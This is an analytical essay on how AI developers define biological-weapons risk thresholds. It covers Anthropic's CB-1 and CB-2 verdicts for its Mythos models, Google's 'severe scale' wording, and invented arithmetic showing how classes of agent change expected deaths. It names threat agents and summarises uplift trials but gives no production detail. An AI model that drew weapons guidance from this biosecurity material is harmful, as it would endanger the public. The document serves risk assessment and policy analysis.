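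Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 places the model "near the border" of CB-2. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances, and that it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic decided against CB-2 because the model was weak at producing original ideas and had poor strategic judgement, often carrying out plans in which it had itself found flaws.

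The strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise with a beneficial goal. Six biologists, three specialists in the subject and three generalists, each worked with a person skilled in using language models. Two of the generalist teams did better than all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that each team's 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

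That conclusion is plausible, but six teams are too few to establish it. If all six were equally good, generalists would take the first two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The result is therefore consistent with specialists having no advantage left, but a small remaining advantage would not be very surprising. Every team also had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how large the gap would have been without it.

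When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists did slightly better. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, but that specialists were still better at spotting small technical problems. The two exercises suggest that the model closes most of the gap between generalists and specialists on paper, in one subject. CB-2 requires much more, since the team must carry the whole project through to a working weapon.

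### What "reached" and "not crossed" mean

Anthropic starts from opposite presumptions for the two thresholds. It said it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary. For CB-2, it weighed the evidence that the model could replace an expert and found it insufficient. "CB-1, but not CB-2" therefore means roughly that Anthropic can't rule out the first ability and hasn't established the second. Most people would take it to mean that tests had shown one ability and excluded the other.

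The system card for Mythos 5.1 makes this misreading easier. Its summary says the model has CB-1 abilities, which means that a person with only basic technical training could get significant help from it in making a known weapon. The detailed section says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model passes the threshold, and that Anthropic has treated earlier models as CB-1 as a precaution. A journalist who read only the summary would report a precaution as a finding. The summary also leaves out deployment and catastrophic damage, which the definition requires.

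Version 2.2 of the policy applied the cautious presumption to every threshold, so Anthropic had to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic presumably could not have shown this for a model "near the border". Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had to say whether a model has crossed each threshold and to assess the overall risk. This gives readers a more direct answer but also allows a close case to count as "not crossed".

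When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said fixed levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough for a strong argument that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

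The verdict on CB-2 has made less difference to safeguards than one might expect. If a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. Anthropic widened its restrictions anyway when it released Mythos 5. The public received the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which passes many biology requests to a weaker model, while vetted users could apply for fuller access. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions sometimes "comically" broad.

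Crossing CB-2 could matter more for security against theft. For models beyond that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt protection roughly equal to the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but it doesn't promise to do so alone. It kept its existing security for Mythos 5 and acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the model. It did not think such states were making this a priority.

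The public explanation of these restrictions is much less precise than the policy. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that models at this level have biological abilities that people could misuse to create "dangerous weapons". That phrase covers CB-1, CB-2 and everything in between, so readers of the page can't tell which class of agent it refers to.

### Separate evidence, but a boundary drawn by experts

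The clearest benefit of the split is that Anthropic uses different tests for different claims. Mythos 5 scored 56% on a virology knowledge test, against an expert average of about 22%, and Anthropic counted the result towards CB-1 only. Under a single heading such as "biological weapons", readers could easily have taken the same score as evidence that the model can invent a pathogen. The tests for CB-2 concern biological design and replacing specialists, which are closer to what a novel agent would require.

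On one measure of prediction in those tests, Mythos 5 did better than 90% of the human participants, who were among the strongest in the American job market for this kind of work. Anthropic still judged that the model was below CB-2, partly because AI systems usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. That is a reasonable adjustment, and Anthropic has seen the same effect in software. But it means that test scores alone can't place a model above the threshold, and that the decision depends on what experts say about the model's originality and judgement.

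Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but criticized how Anthropic had reached that verdict. They thought the human evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, the third gave it zero, and none gave it the top score of 4. The absence of a top score for chemicals is weak evidence, because even if a third of all such experts would have given a 4, a panel of three would include none of them about 30% of the time ((2/3)^3 ≈ 0.3).

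The reviewers also suspected that the model could have scored higher on one automated test, because its computing budget cost much less than the time of the people it competed against. More importantly, they objected that no independent body had checked the conclusion about biology and chemistry, although outside researchers had examined the model's autonomy. This criticism is fair if it refers only to the final judgement, since outside organisations helped run and grade some of the biological tests but did not publish their own view on whether the model had crossed CB-2. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about its own verdict, so a second opinion would have been especially useful.

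Anthropic does not seem to have replied to the review directly, but its policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, which cover all its models every few months. A trust that helps oversee the company can request an outside review. The outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements. This answers part of the criticism, but a Risk Report can appear weeks or months after a model's release, and the critics wanted a check on each major model.

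A separate proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, each tied to something a company can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model or how much correction the model's work needs. The proposal is based on the premise that a company needs evidence about the entire project to show that a model has crossed CB-2, but only one missing step to show that it hasn't.

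A company could truthfully say that its model had not crossed the threshold even if the model greatly raised a team's chance of success, because the model still couldn't do the whole job. If a project needs five kinds of scarce expertise and a team has an independent 20% chance of finding each one, as in the earlier arithmetic, a model that replaces four of them raises the team's overall chance from about 0.03% to 20%, a 625-fold increase.

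Warning levels would commit a company to a response before it saw the results. Somebody would still have to judge where to put them, though, and Anthropic has already found two levels hard to apply. Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible for models that automate AI research. It says nothing similar about biology, even though its treatment of Mythos 5 amounted to an intermediate level that it had not announced in advance.

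In November 2026, Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic's reasons for its verdicts make this worry more serious. Mythos 5.1 stayed below the line largely because it rarely produced new ideas, yet Anthropic advertises the same model's improved reasoning on novel scientific problems. The company wants its models to become more original, so ordinary progress could remove the main obstacle to CB-2. The expert ratings might not give much warning. The median was 2 out of 4 for Mythos Preview in April, and the biologists' median was still 2 for Mythos 5.1 in September, even though Anthropic had by then moved from ruling out CB-2 fairly comfortably to calling it a close decision.

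## One claim worded with each class

OpenAI and Anthropic name a class of threat in their capability thresholds, but Google does not. A fair way to compare these choices is to change only the class of agent in one claim, here that AI makes a mass-casualty biological attack more likely.

| Class named | Likelihood of the attack | Severity | Checkability | Evidence against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
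| None | Highest, because it includes every row below | Anything from dozens of deaths to millions | Very poor | AI gives no help with any class of agent to any kind of attacker |
| Known non-transmissible | Small attacks have happened, but a large one would be much harder | Limited by how many people the attacker can expose | Good | Current models give no help in trials with harmless stand-ins, and attempts don't rise as AI use grows |
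| Known transmissible | No known terrorist attack has started an epidemic | Potentially millions of deaths | Fair | A larger repeat of the trial with 153 novices, using current models, finds no benefit |
| Enhanced transmissible | Probably lower, because the work is harder | Potentially worse than the original agent | Poor | Models keep failing harmless design tests that outside experts consider relevant |
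| Novel transmissible | Probably the lowest | Potentially the worst, and the hardest to predict | Poor, and worse if nobody defines "novel" | Experts with AI keep failing at harmless projects of similar difficulty |
| Category A | No higher than with no class; how much lower is unknown | Few deaths or millions, depending on the agent | Fair, because the list is short and public | AI gives no help with any of the six entries |

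In the likelihood column, only the comparisons with the "None" row are certain, because they follow from the conjunction rule. The others rest on the historical record and the National Academies' judgements about difficulty, so new evidence could change them.

The word "mass-casualty" also narrows the claim, more for some classes than for others. Terrorists have mostly used known, non-transmissible agents, but on a small scale. To kill thousands of people with one, they would probably need large-scale production. An attacker with a transmissible agent wouldn't, because the outbreak would multiply the cases. So a mass-casualty attack could be more likely with a transmissible agent, even though biological attacks in general are clearly more likely with a non-transmissible one. The long record of small attacks is therefore weaker evidence for the claim about known, non-transmissible agents than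 it seems.

Claims about the worst outcomes also tend to be the hardest to refute, because nobody can ethically test whether a novel agent would cause a pandemic. Quoting results for a class that is easier to study doesn't solve this problem.

### Google's threshold

Google's threshold, like the claim with no class, doesn't name a class of biological agent. It appears in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities in its models. Version 3.1 is dated 17 April and was still the newest edition on 23 September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. A model reaches the critical level if, in certain reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The framework doesn't describe the scenarios, and the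 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

This wording is broader than Google's earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, treated biosecurity as a separate subject. The threshold that the Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025 concerned a low-resourced actor's ability to cause "a mass casualty event". Google adopted the present wording that September, when Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats. Measuring expected harm is better in principle because it accounts for both likelihood and severity. But "severe scale" is vaguer than "a mass casualty event", which at least refers to people killed or injured.

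"Severe scale" could also describe either the attack or the increase in expected harm. Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The attack would be severe by any ordinary standard, but the model adds only 100 expected deaths a year. The model has reached the threshold under the first reading but may not have under the second.

Version 3.1 added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's team, supports the lower level because it should lead Google to act on risks earlier, but points out that Google doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. Naming classes of agents would partly explain the difference, though giving a number of deaths would be clearer. Google could,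 for example, assign most attacks with non-transmissible agents to the lower level and epidemics to the higher one, with an exception for a large anthrax attack.

Other companies' rules have similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, partly because the rules often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

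Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the present wording to a model released in November 2025. Google chose its scenarios using public literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its own specialists. It called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because it had so little historical data. It then tested the model with multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and had experts try to extract information that would help an attacker more than the internet would. The answers were generally accurate but lacked novelty and the detail an attacker would need. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and had not reached the critical level.

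Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices. The trial, probably the one with 153 participants, used an older Gemini model. It is mainly evidence about known agents, but Google's published verdict doesn't distinguish known agents from novel ones. Google reported that the model fell short of causing severe harm in some set of scenarios, but didn't say whether the closest case involved a toxin, a known virus or something new.

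Google at first couldn't rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level, but later concluded that it hadn't. Deep Think did reach Google's alert threshold, an early warning set slightly below the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though it scored higher than Deep Think on a set of biology questions and about the same on virology troubleshooting. Google explained that it had revised its framework to reflect real-world harm more closely. That may well be right, since question scores are a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. But without a class of agent or a number of deaths, outsiders can't tell whether the revised method is more accurate or just more lenient.

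In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said the company's models had not yet reached the critical level. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), she also said Google would not launch a model that was reaching that level without appropriate safeguards.

In the forum's comparison of six companies, Amazon's threshold also named no class of agent. Microsoft, like OpenAI, distinguished known threats from novel ones. Its top level, "Critical", covered both a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat and one that makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and use a known threat. Someone who hears only that a model is "Critical" can't tell which of these abilities it has. None of the thresholds the forum listed used the word "transmissible", although that label can change the death toll more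 than any other.

### Spread and origin in one grid

An agent's ability to spread and its origin are separate properties, so they form a grid with two rows for spread and three columns for origin. The top row includes weakly transmissible agents because, like non-transmissible ones, they can't sustain an outbreak.

| | Known | Enhanced | Novel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can't sustain an outbreak | Anthrax, ricin, botulinum toxin and the *Salmonella* used in Oregon | The more lethal anthrax that Aum Shinrikyo planned | A new toxin as deadly as botulinum toxin |
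| Transmissible | Smallpox | A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, as the 2024 US policy defined it | A new virus able to cause a pandemic |

Nearly all the agents in recorded terrorist attacks belong in the top left cell. Moving down the grid mainly increases the possible death toll, and moving right mainly makes an agent harder to produce. The two directions aren't fully independent, because an enhancement that makes an agent spread better can move it from the top row to the bottom.

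Category A agents are all in the "Known" column, but they fall in both rows. Anthrax, botulism and tularemia belong in the top row, and smallpox in the bottom one. Plague and the viral hemorrhagic fevers can pass between people, but the CDC's scores don't show whether they could sustain an outbreak. "Category A" therefore limits the claim to known agents but leaves open whether the agent spreads. It also excludes many known agents, which are in Category B or C or on no list.

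The claim that names no class covers all six cells. Each of the four wordings that combine spread and origin covers one cell, and "Category A" covers parts of two. None of the narrower wordings covers enhanced or novel agents that can't sustain an outbreak, so someone worried about AI-designed toxins would need another wording, such as "a new toxin". Google's threshold covers all six cells, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

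A reason to worry about one row can easily become a reason to worry about the whole grid. Anthropic explains its concern about biological risks partly by saying that a virus could harm people far beyond the group first attacked, which applies mainly to the bottom row.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose there is at most one biological attack a year, and that it uses one of three classes of agent.

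| Class of agent | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known non-transmissible | 2% | 50 | 1 |
| Known transmissible | 0.2% | 100,000 | 200 |
| Novel transmissible | 0.02% | 10 million | 2,000 |
| Any of the three | 2.22% | | 2,201 |

The expected deaths in each row are the chance of the event multiplied by the deaths it would cause. The three chances add up to the chance of some attack because no two of the events can happen in the same year.

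A speaker might round the total and warn of "a 2% risk of an attack that could kill millions". The probability and the death toll come from different rows of the table. Almost all of the 2% belongs to attacks that would kill 50 people, while only the novel agent could kill millions, and the chance of that attack is 0.02%. The speaker has overstated the chance of the worst case by a factor of 111 (the unrounded total of 2.22% divided by 0.02%). A listener who multiplied 2.22% by 10 million would get 222,000 expected deaths a year, about 100 times the true total.

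The problem with the sentence is hard to notice because each part is defensible on its own. There is roughly a 2% chance of an attack, and some attacks could kill millions. A speaker who named the class would have to choose between "a 2% risk of an attack with a known, non-transmissible agent" and "a 0.02% risk of an attack with a novel transmissible agent".

In this example, 90% of attacks would kill 50 people, which is fewer than many conventional attacks kill. A sceptic who concluded from this that biological attacks are a minor problem would be making the opposite mistake, because those attacks account for only one of the 2,201 expected deaths. The novel agent would be involved in fewer than one attack in 100, yet it accounts for 91% of the expected deaths. The average death toll across all possible attacks is about 99,000, far above the typical 50, so neither figure describes the risk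 well by itself.

The result depends heavily on some inputs and hardly at all on others. Each row of the next table changes one probability by a factor of ten.

| Change | Chance of some attack | Expected deaths per year | Share from the novel agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 2.22% | 2,201 | 91% |
| Known non-transmissible rises to 20% | 20.22% | 2,210 | 90% |
| Novel transmissible rises to 0.2% | 2.4% | 20,201 | 99% |
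| Novel transmissible falls to 0.002% | 2.202% | 401 | 50% |

If the common attack becomes ten times as likely, the chance of any attack rises about ninefold, but this adds only nine expected deaths. Making the rare attack ten times as likely multiplies expected deaths by about nine, though it barely changes the chance of an attack. Someone who tracked only the number of attacks would therefore worry more about the first change, even though the second adds more expected deaths.

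The historical record is least informative about the input that matters most. START's database covers 34.5 years. If the yearly chance of an attack with a novel transmissible agent were 0.002%, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 99.9%. At 0.2%, it would still be 93%. Seeing no attacks is almost equally likely in both cases, although expected deaths differ by a factor of 50. Two people can therefore accept all the historical evidence and still disagree enormously about the expected harm. To settle the matter, they would have to rely on indirect evidence about laboratory work, design ability and motives.

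This weakens the argument for concentrating on the rare class but doesn't defeat it. If an attack with a novel agent were 10,000 times less likely than in the original example, it would contribute 0.2 expected deaths a year, fewer than the common attack. Anyone who prioritizes novel agents because of their expected deaths therefore has to argue both that an attack could kill a great many people and that it isn't that unlikely.

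### What a class label leaves open

Naming a precise class of agent still doesn't specify the attacker, the scale of the attack, the period the claim covers or the size of AI's contribution.

The attacker matters because the same model can help some people and not others. Outside testers told Google that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users, but was of minimal use to less trained ones and sometimes made them do worse. The claim that "AI makes an attack with a known agent more likely" might therefore be true for a trained team but false for a novice. Google's threshold is vague about the agent, but it does specify that the attacker has limited resources.

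The claim should state a minimum number of deaths, since "mass-casualty" has no agreed minimum. In the invented example, the chance of an attack is 2.22% if the minimum is 50 deaths, 0.22% if it is 1,000, and 0.02% if it is a million. Stating such a minimum already excludes much of what a class label would exclude. Naming a transmissible agent doesn't imply a large outbreak, because health authorities might contain it early.

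The period can change a figure just as much. If the yearly chance of some attack stays at 2.22%, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 20%, so "a 2% risk" and "a 20% risk" can describe the same danger. The date also determines which models the claim covers. Google's tests from November 2025 are evidence about Gemini 3 Pro, but they can't establish what the models of late 2026 can do.

Speakers leave out AI's contribution more often than any other part of the claim, even though it is what the claim is about. "AI doubles the risk" could describe either attack in the invented example. Doubling the chance of the common attack would add two percentage points to the yearly risk and one expected death. Doubling the chance of the attack with a novel agent would add only 0.02 percentage points, but 2,000 expected deaths.

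AI could even make attacks less likely while raising expected deaths. Suppose it leads some would-be poisoners to try a transmissible agent instead, so that the chance of the common attack falls from 2% to 1.8% and the chance of an attack with a known transmissible agent rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. The chance of some attack falls from 2.22% to 2.12%, while expected deaths rise from 2,201 to about 2,301. It would then be true that AI makes attacks with known transmissible agents more likely, but false that it makes biological attacks more likely. The conjunction rule still holds, because it limits the probability of an event and these claims are about changes in probability.

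A claim about AI's overall effect should account for its help to defenders as well as attackers. In July 2026, Google announced a biosecurity effort that Axios described as a bet that AI can stop bioweapons. If such work succeeds, it could reduce the chance or size of an epidemic even while models make some laboratory tasks easier.

It also matters whether the speaker means one model or AI in general. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so its threshold counts all the help its model gives. But when deciding whether to release the model, Google may consider what rival models can already do. If they are equally capable and poorly protected, Google may judge that its own model adds little risk. Several companies could each correctly conclude this about their own model, while the models together made an attack much more likely.

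A speaker can supply all four missing parts without naming a pathogen, as in this claim: "By 2028, compared with a world without generative AI, AI will at least double the yearly chance that a small group without state support uses an enhanced transmissible agent to start an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people." Readers could dispute every part of that claim, but they couldn't check it by counting attacks. If the chance doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% a year, the average wait for such an epidemic would fall only from 500 years to 250. The evidence would have to come from trials, tests of design ability and forecasts, each matched to the attacker and class of agent in the claim.
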